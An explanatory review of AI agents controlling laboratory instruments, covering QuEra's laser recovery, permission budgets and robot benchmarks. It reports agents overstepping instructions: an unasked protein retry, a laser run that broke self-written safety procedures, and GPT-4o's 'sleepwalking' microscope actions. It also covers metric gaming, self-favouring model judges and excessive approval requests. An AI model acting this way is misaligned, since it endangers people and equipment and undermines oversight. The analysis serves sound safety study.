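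Most of the gain came from changing the script's structure. The specialists' version copied the sequence of steps a person performs at the bench. Claude's version reads the instruments first and chooses its steps based on the readings, so if the frequency has barely moved, it adjusts only one or two controls.

QuEra's engineers set the limits, reviewed the work and decided what counted as proof. The company says they reviewed every step, but the cycle ran unattended at night, so they must have done much of the review afterwards by reading the records. The laser specialist, Evgeny Ostroumov, more than once stopped Claude from pursuing something that looked right but wasn't. Claude couldn't diagnose faults in the physical equipment.

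Even when the end product is a fixed program, somebody has to decide how much freedom the agent gets while developing it. QuEra could give the agent a lot of freedom because a failed attempt left the laser unlocked, as it was at the start, and the agent could try again without using up a sample. The devices also enforced their own limits, whatever the agent requested. A laboratory that wanted an agent to develop a method for cutting up rare tissue would have to let it practise on other material.

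### How well the program worked

QuEra tested the finished program on seven classes of disturbance, including blocked beams, vibration, electrical noise and frequency jumps of different sizes. The program received no information about which one had occurred. Across 100 trials of each class, it recovered the right frequency in 695 of 700 trials, or 99.3 percent.

Faults that left the wavelength unchanged took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds to fix, and the hardest faults took roughly 10 to 14 seconds. A human expert needs 5 to 10 minutes, so even the hardest recoveries were at least 20 times faster. The difference would be greater at night, because the expert's time doesn't include the drive to the lab.

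QuEra attributes all five misses to a single problem with the testbed. In each case the program correctly reported that it had not recovered the lock, and the laser was back on target before the next trial. Accurate reporting matters more than the exact success rate, because the laboratory can call a person when the program reports a failure, but nobody would know to do so if it falsely reported success.

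The laser also changed modes by itself 43 times during the weeks of the project, and the system recovered each time. These faults are more realistic than planted ones because the testbed stood in a working laboratory with people walking past. However, some may have occurred while the program was still changing, and 43 successes don't rule out an occasional failure.

The program on the testbed is ordinary code that runs without Claude. QuEra planned to move it to live machines next. The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Uses Anthropic AI Agent to Automate Critical Quantum Computer Process* points out that the project covered one subsystem and doesn't show that an agent could maintain a whole quantum computer.

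### Tuning with the agent in the loop

QuEra also asked the agent to improve the lock's quality, which depends on 12 interacting feedback settings. The agent stayed in control for this work, changing the settings, measuring the noise at every frequency in the band, and using the result to choose the next change. If a change broke the lock, the system reversed that change. None of the roughly 12,500 evaluations made the laser change modes.

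QuEra reports that the tuning cut the remaining frequency noise by a factor of five. In the account that noze summarises, the error signal that the agent was trying to reduce fell by a factor of ten, from 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts. Both figures could be correct if they describe different quantities. Before the tuning, the unattended laser lost its lock 1.6 times an hour, which would mean about 30 losses in 19 hours. Afterwards, it stayed locked throughout a test of about that length.

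An agent can improve the number it is optimising without improving what that number is supposed to represent. QuEra checked for this with an instrument the agent could not influence. A specialist also tuned the laser from scratch, without seeing the agent's settings. The results were nearly the same, except that the specialist's settings added noise near 220 kHz, outside the range people normally watch. The agent's settings reduced that noise about a thousandfold.

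The agent later found settings for a second wavelength in one night, running unattended. QuEra wants to turn the tuning work into a standalone tool too, but as of August 2026 the tuning still required the agent.

### Choosing between a fixed program and a live agent

For laser recovery, the fixed program is clearly the better choice. An engineer can read it before it runs, and it applies the same rules every time, so its results in 700 trials are evidence of how it will handle the next recovery. A live agent may respond differently to the same readings, and its behaviour may change when the developer updates the model. It may also be slower. The vision-language model in AEGIS, the pipetting monitor, took 5.5 seconds to assess one transfer, longer than QuEra's program needs to recover from the slowest of its easy faults.

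The approach also works outside laser experiments. *Quantitative control and recording of materials-synthesis processes using an automated experimentation platform* (2026) describes an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash that lists an experiment's devices, settings and waiting times in a structured file. The researchers validate the file and its code, then save both as presets and reuse them.

Somebody has to review a program that an agent has written. QuEra's *Teaching AI Helpers the House Rules* (2026) describes the company's rules for agents that write code. The rules become stricter as the code gets closer to the hardware. The agent must state which checks it ran, which passed or failed, and what it left unchecked. The reviewer most needs to know what was left unchecked, because a fault in a plausible change to a calibration routine may not appear until a later experiment.

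A live agent makes more sense when the right next step depends on results that nobody can list in advance. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 Sol helps run quantum computing experiments* (2026) describes one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Beatriz Yankelevich, a graduate student, gave the agent written instructions for each measurement on a six-qubit chip. The agent chose the settings, ran the measurement, and either refined it or used the result in the next measurement. Yankelevich can leave agents running overnight and correct them from a phone.

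The agent completed the standard sequence with little help when the signals were clear. When they were weak or noisy, it took longer and sometimes needed an experienced researcher. The cases that justify using a live agent are therefore often the ones in which it is least reliable. OpenAI, which sells the model, doesn't report a success rate, so the account shows that the arrangement is useful to one group but not how often it fails.

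noze concludes that in every published MHS project the agent produced a fixed program or procedure and then left. That describes QuEra's recovery program well, but not its tuning work, or the projects at Carnegie Mellon and Washington, where the agent interpreted results during the experiment. Laboratories can also combine the two approaches. A fixed program could handle the known faults, and an agent could examine the instruments when the program reports that it has failed.

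### Carnegie Mellon's second plate

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used an agent to measure a dose-response curve, which shows how a substance's effect changes with its concentration. Connecting the instruments and cameras across three computers took about eight hours, whereas a vendor's installation typically takes several weeks. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* counts a completed curve as part of the eight hours, while noze counts only the drivers and the software that coordinates them. Anthropic says the experiments then ran about three times faster than before.

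The team first created six faults:

- a missing plate;
- a rotated plate;
- a plate reader that was already busy;
- a disconnected camera;
- a device that didn't respond;
- an active emergency stop.

The system blocked all six mistakes before any device moved. This is encouraging because such mistakes are common and potentially expensive, but all of them were present before the run started. The test doesn't show what the system would do if the arm dropped a plate halfway through a run.

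The experiment used a coloured dye in place of a drug and ran without human intervention. The first series had a top concentration of 200 micrograms per millilitre (µg/mL). The readings levelled off at high concentrations, and the fitted curve had an R² below 0.9. R² measures how much of the variation in the readings the curve accounts for, and a perfect fit has an R² of 1. The agent judged the first fit too poor, discarded the plate, and ran a new one with a top concentration of 100 µg/mL. The second curve fitted well, and the agent accepted it.

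The researchers had designed the agent to evaluate the curve and adjust the range, so it didn't exceed its authority. An expert would probably have done the same. But *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* argues that the decision combined three permissions that a laboratory should grant separately: to judge whether a measurement is good enough, to use up another plate, and to change the experiment. The published account doesn't explain who set the limits of these permissions or when the agent would have had to ask.

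The distinction would matter with a real drug. When a dye's readings level off, the plate reader has probably reached the top of its range, so a lower concentration would give better data. A plateau in a drug's response may instead be the drug's maximum effect, which is one of the things the experiment is supposed to measure.

Suppose that a drug produces half its maximum effect at 150 µg/mL and follows the simplest kind of dose-response curve. The effect at concentration *c*, as a fraction of the maximum, is

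*c* / (*c* + 150).

At 200 µg/mL the effect is 57 percent of the maximum, and at 100 µg/mL it is 40 percent. If the agent halves the top concentration, the second series never reaches the halfway point. A curve fitted to the remaining points could still have an excellent R², but the researcher would have to estimate the drug's potency by extrapolating beyond the data.

Rejecting plates for a poor fit can also bias the record. If random error puts one in five sound plates below the fit threshold and the agent discards them, the assay will look more precise than it is. An agent allowed to repeat a plate should therefore have to save the first plate's readings and record why it rejected them.

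### A person decides when to stop at Washington

In Zihao Song's quantitative PCR set-up at the University of Washington, the agent does the tedious work of watching the DNA signal, then asks the researcher whether to stop.

This arrangement suits a decision that someone nearby makes once per run. It works less well at night, because the cycles continue until someone answers. If each cycle takes 90 seconds, ten more run during a 15-minute delay. In some uses of PCR, extra cycles mostly add unwanted by-products.

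A request for approval therefore needs a default for when nobody answers, and the default should be the option that is easier to reverse. A person can usually run more cycles on a cooled PCR sample, but can't undo cycles that have already run. If nobody replies within a few minutes, the agent could cool the sample and let a person decide in the morning whether to run more cycles, unless the experiment requires an uninterrupted run.

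### The cost of waiting for approval

QuEra's agent often stopped to ask for confirmation before actions it considered even slightly risky. Some experiments sat paused all night because nobody was there to reply. The team said they preferred an overly cautious agent to one that wasn't cautious enough.

There is a good case for that preference, because an approval requirement that actually blocks the action protects the equipment even when the agent's reasoning is wrong. A damaged laser could stop the project for much longer than a night without experiments on a testbed. Approval also gives an expert the chance to notice a misunderstanding early, as Ostroumov did.

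Waiting for human approval may remove the reason for using an agent. QuEra wanted experiments to run overnight, and an agent that must wait for a sleeping engineer's approval does no better than a script that stops at the first error. A person who receives dozens of routine requests may also start approving them by reflex. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* adds that a laboratory should compare the agent with its existing work, including the mistakes, delays and 4 a.m. plate changes, rather than with a person who never makes errors.

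Both arguments concern how often the agent should ask, but at QuEra the agent also decided what counted as risky. Claude's judgement of risk was unreliable. It stopped before harmless steps in QuEra's project, and at Genentech it retried a bubbly protein sample without asking and made the bubbles worse. A written list of actions that need approval would help with both problems.

That list has to be enforced outside the model. In *I Gave Claude a Laser*, a physicist let Claude Opus 4.5 control a small laser diode and asked it to estimate the current at which the diode starts to emit laser light, without reaching that current. Warnings about eye injuries made no difference. In six runs, the physicist asked the model to write a safe procedure first, and it wrote sensible ones but didn't follow them. Five of those runs produced laser light, and the sixth avoided it only by accident. One run did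 succeed, after the physicist supplied the usual range of threshold currents, the right voltage and a specific light level at which to stop.

The test ran each prompt only a few times on a model from late 2025, and newer models may do much better. The physicist's recommendation of hardware interlocks still makes sense, because a limit in the power supply costs little and works with any model.

### Approving a budget instead of each step

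A permission budget lets an agent work without constant approval. A person approves a set of actions in advance and limits the material, time and instrument use the agent may put into them. The agent has to ask only when it needs to take another action or exceed a limit.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* describes such a budget at the University of Toronto. The agent chose which samples from a plate of 28 reactions to inject into an analytical instrument. Before the campaign, a researcher approved the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the permitted wells and a maximum of 20 injections. A separate switch allowed the agent to start.

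The longest period without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes. In that time the agent submitted 13 wells for measurement and analysed 16 results. If every injection had needed approval, the work could have stopped at the first one, as it did at QuEra.

The software refused or deferred 12 of 465 tool calls, mostly for routine reasons. One came before the researcher had switched the agent on. The others involved duplicate requests, a full queue, or an instrument already in use. None was for a forbidden method or an injection beyond the limit. The campaign is therefore good evidence that the software could keep requests in order, but it didn't test whether the budget would stop an agent that tried to exceed it. The researchers didn't test the emergency stop either.

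The interface also had no way to amend an approved campaign. About 20 minutes after approving this one, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the budget to 30 injections. The change went straight into the database, bypassing the approval step. Researchers often change their minds, and a system without a proper way to record this will encourage them to work around it.

A larger injection budget can also change how the agent works. The Toronto group replayed the measurements on a simulated instrument that returned the stored data for each well the agent selected. With moderate budgets, the agent typically measured the best reaction at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. With 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in sequence and reached the best one at the 21st. Only one replay used that budget,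 so the effect needs confirmation. If it is real, a researcher who wants a quick answer should say so in the objective and avoid allowing extra injections just in case.

Budgets can also apply to human approvals. In Wang and colleagues' trapped-ion system, an operator can approve a sensitive command for a set number of uses. In *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (2026), the agent may run new measurement sequences without a person if software confirms that all values are within range. It may read the control code and instrument drivers, but a person has to approve any change to them. Without that restriction, an agent could remove the limits on its own commands.

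### Equipment, samples and the meaning of the experiment

Carnegie Mellon's lower concentration was safe for every machine involved. Most limits that a driver can enforce, such as a maximum temperature or laser power, protect equipment. They apply to every experiment on the device, so an engineer can set them once.

Limits that protect a sample, such as the highest temperature an enzyme tolerates, have to change with the sample. Some of these limits apply to a running total instead of a single value. For example, ten transfers could each be small enough but together use up a patient's tissue. The software has to track the total, and someone who knows the sample has to supply the maximum.

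Numerical limits protect the validity of an experiment less well than they protect the equipment or the sample. An agent could move the untreated control wells to the edge of the plate, where evaporation is faster, without exceeding any limit. It could also change the concentration range after seeing the first results. Either change might be reasonable, but it could invalidate the planned comparison. The researcher therefore has to list which features of the design must stay fixed, and the software has to check each new plan against that list.

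### Permissions for one assay

In an invented example, a laboratory has 500 µg of a scarce compound that may block an enzyme. Each plate tests eight concentrations, starting at 200 µg/mL and halving each time, with three copies of the series. The robot starts each copy with 200 µL at the top concentration, which contains 40 µg of the compound, so a plate uses 120 µg. The laboratory lets the agent run the planned plate and at most one repeat alone, which leaves at least 260 µg for the researcher.

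If the agent needs approval and nobody answers within 15 minutes, it stores the plate at 4 °C and starts nothing new. A researcher who expects the strongest wells to exceed the plate reader's range can approve a response before the run, such as one repeat at 100 µg/mL if the reader reports an overload. Carnegie Mellon's second plate would then fall within the budget. The agent would still need a person's approval to respond to a poor fit with no overload.

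| Permission | Action | Limit or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Read temperatures, logs and existing camera pictures | Uses no sample |
| Allowed | Pause before adding the enzyme | The reaction has not started |
| Allowed | Stop the robot when a sensor reports a fault | A lost plate costs less than a collision |
| Allowed within a budget | Replace a tip that did not attach | Two retries per pickup |
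| Allowed within a budget | Read the plate again | Two extra readings within five minutes, because the reaction continues |
| Allowed within a budget | Repeat the plate unchanged after a recorded equipment fault | One repeat, using 120 µg |
| Needs approval | Repeat the plate because the curve fits poorly | The poor fit may be a real result |
| Needs approval | Change the top concentration | The new range may miss the effect |
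| Needs approval | Leave wells out of the analysis | The agent has already seen their results |
| Needs approval | Use more than 240 µg of the compound | The rest is for the researcher's follow-up work |
| Forbidden | Delete the readings from a rejected plate | Others need them to judge the accepted one |
| Forbidden | Change its own budget, the driver or the safety limits | The limits would no longer restrict the agent |
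| Forbidden | Reset an emergency stop | Somebody may be within reach of the arm |

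## Testing agents on instruments and in simulated laboratories

To set permissions like these, a laboratory needs to know how often an agent makes mistakes and what kinds. Developers test agents with everything from multiple-choice questions to runs on real equipment. Realistic tests cost more per trial, so they usually have far fewer trials.

### Five levels of testing

| Test | What a pass establishes | What it leaves unknown |
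|---|---|---|
| Questions about laboratory work | The model knows the answer when somebody else has framed the question | Whether it would notice the problem by itself during an experiment |
| A written protocol | The steps agree with an expert's | Whether a machine can carry them out |
| Acceptance by a simulator | The machine would accept the commands | Whether the commands perform the right experiment |
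| A simulated robot | The system can choose actions and move objects in a simplified world | How real liquids, glass and delays would affect it |
| A real instrument | The system worked with that equipment and those samples | How often it would work, and whether it would work elsewhere |

The middle levels can miss a lot: AutoLabs's F1 score ignored amounts, and LabscriptAI's simulation couldn't detect a contaminated control.

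An agent's result at one level of testing doesn't determine its result at the next. For example, a robot trained by demonstration may reliably put beakers on a balance even if the model controlling it couldn't answer a question about weighing. The right test therefore depends on the decision the laboratory has to make. A simulator is enough to check whether an agent requests forbidden temperatures, but only a physical measurement can show whether it dispenses 5 µL accurately.

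### LABSHIELD and hazard recognition

*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise danger in a laboratory and plan a safe response. A robot photographed 164 tasks at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood (a ventilated cabinet for work with dangerous vapours), using cameras on its head, body and wrists. Some tasks were harmless. In others, the correct response was to check the work, stop and alert a person, or refuse.

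The researchers wrote 1,439 multiple-choice questions about these scenes. In a second, more open-ended test, each model had to list what was unsafe, explain the danger and write a plan. The safety score is the average of ten measures from the second test.

| | Multiple choice | Safety score, out of 100 | High-risk tasks rated too safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0% | 87.3 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7 | 32.9% |
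| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6 | 22.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.2% | 51.2 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7 | 28.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 72.1% | 17.6 | 97.1% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice accuracy is a poor predictor of safety, which is true among models with similar accuracy. Models with accuracy between 72 and 74 percent had safety scores ranging from 17.6 to 51.2. But across all 26 models in the main results, the two scores have a correlation of about 0.58, so the questions help separate weak models from strong ones.

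The scoring may explain part of the gap between models and people. Several of the ten measures compare a model's list of hazards with the annotators' list, so a model loses points for naming a real hazard that the annotators left out. The trained people probably shared the annotators' conventions. The share of high-risk tasks rated too safe is easier to interpret, and even the best model in the main results rated more than a fifth of them too safe.

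The plans also show the danger of letting a model grade an agent's work. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, gave its own plans 78.4 out of 100 for feasibility and safety, but only 32.9 percent of them matched the experts' plans. It gave the trained people's plans 88.4, and 85.4 percent of those matched the experts' plans.

The models had particular trouble with transparent glassware. Attention maps, which estimate how much each part of a picture influences a model's answer, showed that the models focused on opaque, high-contrast objects and gave little weight to the glass. Sharper pictures helped the models recognise glassware and hazard symbols, and wrist cameras were more useful than distant ones for judging fine details. Laboratories could apply both findings when choosing and positioning cameras.

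No robot moved in response to the models' answers, so a good score doesn't show that an agent would stop in the middle of a run. In the laser-diode test described earlier, Claude wrote sensible safety procedures and then didn't follow them.

### LabUtopia and AutoBio

Simulated laboratories let developers test a robot's movements without breaking anything. *LabUtopia* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents one for chemistry, with tasks at five levels of difficulty. The easiest need a single action, such as pouring or pressing a button. The hardest require a robot on wheels to carry a container between two areas of the laboratory.

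LabUtopia represents a liquid as many particles and repeatedly adjusts their positions so that the liquid keeps roughly the right density. For chemical reactions, it combines a database of 200 common substances with GPT-4o mini, which predicts the products and any colour change. The simulated liquid takes the predicted colour even if the prediction is wrong.

Li and colleagues trained two robot policies, ACT and Diffusion Policy, on 150 recordings of each task and tested them in 60 attempts. An attempt succeeded only if the objects stayed in the right state for two seconds after the robot finished.

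ACT, the better of the two on most of the harder tasks, succeeded at single actions 72 to 97 percent of the time, but its success rate fell quickly on longer tasks. In a seven-step task of drying beakers, it completed the first step in 81 percent of attempts, the second in 42 percent, the third in 20 percent and the last in none. Each small error leaves the arm or the glassware in a slightly unfamiliar position for the next step. ACT also did poorly with unfamiliar shapes and sizes. After training on objects of several sizes, it picked up familiar ones 31 percent of the time and new ones less than 2 percent.

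These policies were fairly simple, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test any vision-language-action policies. AutoBio tests such policies on biology tasks. Lan and colleagues made digital copies of real laboratory instruments and added specialised physics for tasks that depend on precise movement. According to *LabDex* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), AutoBio also simulates the changing instrument displays that a robot has to read and the transparent materials it has to recognise in order to use the equipment.

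### How Labference separates choice from execution

A single success rate combines errors of choice with errors of movement, which need different improvements. For example, a robot can fail a weighing task by moving the wrong weight or by dropping the right one. *Labference*, a benchmark of simulated laboratory tasks that Liu, Yang and colleagues released in November 2026, scores choice and movement separately.

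In the weighing task, a sample is already on a balance, and the robot has to bring the total to a target by adding standard weights of 10, 20, 50 or 100 g. If the target is 200 g, the robot has to add the 50 g weight when the balance reads 150 g, or the 20 g weight when it reads 180 g. If the robot drops the weight beside the pan, the reading stays the same and the robot still has to add that weight, so an agent that assumed its first attempt had worked would stop too early.

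The simulated balance calculates its reading from the force on the pan, so moving a weight to the right coordinates isn't enough to complete the task. The robot must release the correct weight, and the reading must stay within 1 g of the target for three seconds.

Liu and colleagues tested two vision-language-action policies, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.5, after training each on 180 demonstrations. They also tested a system in which a GPT model controlled the robot using camera images and the robot's reported position. All three attempted the easy version of the task, which needs only one added weight.

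| System | Trials | Chose the right weight | Completed the task | Completed after a right choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 50 | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 50 | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| GPT-driven control | 10 | 10 | 8 | 80% |

The last column is calculated from the published figures. After choosing the right weight, π0.5 finished as often as the GPT-driven system, although these percentages come from only ten cases each. The large difference in overall success came from how often each system chose the right weight. A developer who saw only that π0.5 completed 16 percent of its trials might work on improving its grip, which would not fix most of the failures.

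Picking one of the four weights at random would be right 25 percent of the time, so neither policy showed any sign of using the balance reading. In one trial, the balance read 170 g and the target was 180 g, but π0.5 added the 100 g weight. GR00T-N1.5 added 50 g in a similar case. Both moved the weight successfully. The researchers also saw the policies choose the same weight repeatedly when the required amount changed, but they haven't yet counted how often.

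In both of the GPT-driven system's failures, a poor grip let the weight slip or fall. The system made the correct choice in all ten trials, which is encouraging. The starting conditions varied, but it's unclear from the report whether they varied as much as in the policies' 50 trials, so the two sets of trials are not a controlled comparison.

The system was also very slow, taking about 30 minutes of model computation and 50 seconds of movement per trial. The simulator pauses its physics while a model is computing, so the delay didn't affect the score. On a real bench, a half-hour delay wouldn't affect a solid weight, but a 10-minute enzyme assay would finish long before the robot acted.

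### Paired evidence and assisted continuations

Labference's paired tests are designed to expose robots that make the right choice for the wrong reason. For example, a policy that always picks the 20 g weight will be right whenever the task happens to need 20 g. The two trials in a pair have the same target and layout, but the sample's mass differs, so the balance shows a different reading and the robot needs a different weight.

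For a 180 g target, one trial might start at 130 g and the other at 160 g. The robot has to choose 50 g in the first and 20 g in the second, and it gets credit only if both are correct. A policy that always chose 20 g would be right in half of these trials but would score zero on the pairs. Random guessing would get both right about 6 percent of the time (0.25 × 0.25).

Assisted continuations are meant to find the cause of a failure. The researchers save the state of the simulation at a decision, let the system continue by itself, then return to the same state and give it one kind of help:

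- **State.** The system receives the visible facts, such as "the balance reads 160 g".
- **Decision.** It receives a correct next step, such as "add the 20 g weight".
- **Geometry.** It receives the positions of the objects it might need.
- **Skill.** A separate controller attempts the movement that the system has chosen, even if the choice is wrong.

The benefit of each kind of help is the average change in the outcome over *N* saved states:

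Δ = (1/*N*) × Σ (*outcome with help* − *outcome without help*).

Suppose that a policy completes four of 20 weighings by itself, five when it is given the balance reading, and 15 when it is told which weight to move. The reading raises the success rate by 0.05, and the correct choice raises it by 0.55. The policy's main problem is therefore choosing the right weight, rather than reading the display or moving the weight, so better cameras would help very little.

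Liu and colleagues have defined both methods and two further groups of tasks, but haven't yet run any of them. In one group, the robot loads two tubes of equal mass into opposite slots of a 12-slot centrifuge. If the first tube lands in slot 2 instead of the intended slot 1, the second has to go into slot 8 instead of slot 7. In the other, the robot has to retrieve a tube after somebody has moved the rack, and the tube may look the same as its neighbours.

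Assisted continuations are well suited to a simulator because they need the same physical state several times, and a simulator can restore it. A laboratory could approximate them with solid weights, which a person can put back in their starting positions, but nobody can exactly restore a partly mixed reaction.

### LabDex on a real robot and in simulation

LabDex has versions of its tasks for a simulated robot and a real one, an arm with a five-fingered hand, which allows a rare comparison between the two. The tasks range from single skills, such as lifting a flask, to a seven-step procedure for adding salt to a flask through a funnel. The researchers tested three policies, with 50 trials of each task.

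The best policy, π0.5, averaged 57 percent on single skills with the real robot. It scored 92 percent at putting down an object it already held but only 12 percent at pressing a heater's switch. Tang and colleagues suggest the low score on the switch may be because the robot has no sense of touch. None of the policies completed the seven-step procedure. In its best trial, π0.5 got through five steps and then failed to remove the funnel. π0.5 lifted a 200 mL beaker in every trial when the beaker stood alone, but in none when a similar 100 mL beaker stood nearby.

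| π0.5's success at a single skill | Real robot | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a round-bottom flask | 12% | 56% |
| Lift a graduated cylinder | 4% | 26% |
| Pour from the cylinder into the flask | 78% | 72% |
| Put the cylinder back on the table | 92% | 92% |
| Put a beaker on a balance | 90 to 94% | 2% |

Simulated scores are sometimes higher and sometimes lower than real ones, so a laboratory can't predict a real score by subtracting a fixed amount from the simulated one. The gap is even larger for ACT, which poured from the cylinder into the flask in 74 percent of simulated trials but never on the real robot.

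Some of these differences may come from the amount of training data rather than the simulated physics. The policies trained on 200 demonstrations for the real tasks but only 50 for the simulated ones. In a separate test, π0.5's success rose from 30 percent with 50 demonstrations to 100 percent with 200. The smaller training set could therefore explain a low score in simulation, but not why lifting the flask was easier there.

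The 2 percent score for the balance probably has another cause. Each trial in that test began with the beaker already in the robot's hand, in a slightly randomised position. In a longer simulated task, the robot picked up a 200 mL beaker itself in 29 of 50 trials and put it on the balance in 27 of those. If the simulated balance had been the obstacle, those placements would have failed too. The starting position or the separate training for each task is a more likely explanation, and either could change a score even if the robot's physical surroundings stayed the same.

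### What simulated liquids, friction and glassware leave out

A particle model that simulates pouring realistically may still omit the drop that clings to a pipette tip, the foam on a protein solution or the water that evaporates from the edge of a plate. These effects can determine the result of an assay, even though a robot could pour from a beaker successfully without a model of them.

Some current tests check much more basic behaviour. *Lab2Sim* (2026) describes a way to build simulations of equipment from videos of people and robots using it. One of its tests uses separatory funnels, glass vessels with a valve at the bottom for draining the lower of two layers of liquid. A simulated funnel passes if it holds liquid with the valve closed and drains through the outlet when the valve opens, without leaking through the glass. A funnel that passed could still leave the wrong amount of liquid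 behind.

Bubbles and vapour can also obscure a camera's view. *DexBioLab* (2026) adds flames, vapour and bubbles to simulated biology tasks because earlier robot benchmarks rarely included them. This tests whether a robot can cope with a changing view. To test recovery from a pipetting failure, a simulator would also have to model how a bubble reduces the volume of liquid in the tip.

Simulators usually give each object a fixed friction value. On a real bench, friction changes when a flask gets wet, a glove leaves a residue or a gripper pad wears down. Developers can vary the value between trials, as *LabRobFail* did to produce failures, but they have to guess the range. They also have to guess which properties to vary, and they may not think of a cap that sticks because a solution has dried in its thread.

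Glass causes problems for sensors as well as for models. Depth cameras estimate the distance to each point in a scene, but their estimates are often wrong for glass because light passes through it or reflects off it. A simulator can calculate the exact distance to a simulated flask, so its depth images would give a robot more accurate information than it could get in a real laboratory. Li and colleagues therefore leave depth images out of LabUtopia by default.

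Many simulators also don't count the time an agent spends thinking. PhyBench, a simulated physics laboratory described in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), runs its instruments on simulated time, so a slow model or network connection doesn't affect them. This makes experiments repeatable and keeps server delays from distorting comparisons. But to test whether an agent can stop a reaction in time, a developer has to let the simulated reaction continue while the agent decides.

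An agent's wrong decisions in simulation are more likely than its failed movements to recur in a real laboratory. A policy that ignores the reading on a simulated balance will probably ignore a real one too. LabDex suggests a grasp that fails in simulation may succeed with real glass and a better starting position. Movements that succeed in simulation still need a physical test, because they depend on properties that the simulator only approximates.

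### AFMBench and the atomic force microscope

An atomic force microscope moves a fine tip, mounted on a flexible arm called a cantilever, across a surface. The arm bends as the tip meets bumps and hollows, and the instrument uses the bending to build an image. The operator must choose settings for the scan and for the feedback that keeps the tip at the right distance. A mistake can damage the tip or produce features in the image that aren't on the sample.

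Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, connected language models to an atomic force microscope and wrote AFMBench, a set of 100 tasks for testing them. A basic task might be to change one scan setting, and an advanced one might be to take an image and calculate the surface roughness. The researchers classed 56 tasks as basic and 44 as advanced, and 69 of the 100 required more than one tool.

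In this system, a planner sends each task to one of two agents. The microscope agent searches the instrument's documentation and writes Python code to control it. The data agent improves and analyses images. Either agent can pass the task on or mark it as finished. If a script fails, the error message goes back to the agent, which can try up to 20 times.

Each model attempted every task three times. A correct result scored 1, a partly correct one 0.5 and an incorrect one 0. Researchers checked the settings and images in the microscope's software, and verified measurements such as roughness with a separate program. These checks are stronger evidence than the agent's own report. However, the microscope agent was active in only 66 of the 100 tasks, so the other 34 presumably tested analysis of saved images more than control of the instrument.

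GPT-4o scored 65 percent overall and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 32.8 percent. GPT-4o scored 88.3 percent on tasks that needed only the documentation, but 23.3 percent on those that combined documentation with image analysis. The researchers also sorted the failures by cause:

| Type of error | Example | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The script doesn't run or gives a tool the wrong values | 21.7% | 32.0% |
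| Agent choice | A request to take an image goes to the data agent | 1.3% | 27.3% |
| Tool choice | The right agent calls the wrong tool | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Disobeyed instructions | The agent does more than the user asked | 15.0% | 7.0% |

GPT-4o's four figures add up to 38.3 percent, although the paper gives the model's total error rate as 29 percent. The paper may have counted some runs in more than one category, or one of the figures may be wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a total error rate of 51.7 percent, and more than half of its errors came from choosing the wrong agent. Llama 3.3 had a total error rate of 60.7 percent, and about half of its errors came from bad code.

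All four models date from 2024, so the scores are out of date. By 2026, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 could write and run control code for a trapped-ion experiment, and at most stages it needed only occasional advice. Mandal and colleagues have published the tasks, so a laboratory with a similar microscope can test a current model on them.

The types of error may stay relevant after the scores are out of date. In one case, GPT-4o moved the microscope's tip when the user had told it only to change the cantilever. In another, it took an image and measured friction as instructed, then kept taking further actions. The researchers call this "sleepwalking". A test that checked only the final image could give full marks to an agent that had risked damaging the tip, so the scorer also has to examine the agent's commands.

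To reduce the danger, the researchers withheld the documentation for critical operations such as laser alignment and factory calibration. This makes a harmful command less likely but doesn't block it as an interlock would. A model might still remember the command from its training data or guess it from a similar one.

### Materials questions and skill at the instrument

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than GPT-4o on earlier question-answering tests in materials science, but much worse on AFMBench. Mandal and colleagues conclude that knowing a subject doesn't necessarily make a model a good agent in it.

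The types of error make this plausible. Claude scored 85.3 percent on tasks that needed only the documentation, almost as good as GPT-4o. Most of the gap between the two models came from Claude sending work to the wrong agent, which questions about the properties of glass would not test. The researchers also connected Claude through the Model Context Protocol instead of their original software and got similar results, so the original connection probably did not cause the gap.

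Still, two models ranking in the opposite order is weak evidence about models in general. Choosing the wrong agent is also partly a result of the system's design, because a single agent with all the tools couldn't make that mistake. When the researchers compared the two designs on ten tasks, GPT-4o scored 70 percent with several agents and 58 percent with one, while the other models' scores hardly changed. Each design had 30 runs, so GPT-4o's difference amounts to fewer than four correct answers.

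The wording of a request also affected whether GPT-4o completed all or only part of a task that involved taking images at several contact forces, and detailed instructions helped. A fair test should therefore include several wordings, especially if the laboratory's users will write their own requests.

A laboratory choosing a model can use a question test to rule out those that lack basic knowledge. It then needs to try the remaining models with its own tools and instructions, because their ranking could change with different tools.

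### How much a small trial can prove

Physical trials take time and materials, so researchers often run only a few. Zhu and Cai note that a single completed run can show that something is feasible but reveals little about rare failures. A confidence interval quantifies this uncertainty by giving the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a result.

For *n* trials with an observed success rate *p*, a common method, the Wilson interval, gives

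(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. If every trial succeeds, it is simpler to ask how low the true rate could be. A system with success rate *r* will succeed *n* times in a row with probability *r*ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a one-sided 95 percent bound.

| Result | Compatible true rate |
|---|---|
| Labference: GPT-driven control completed 8 of 10 weighings | 49 to 94% |
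| Labference: the same system chose the right weight in 10 of 10 | At least 74% |
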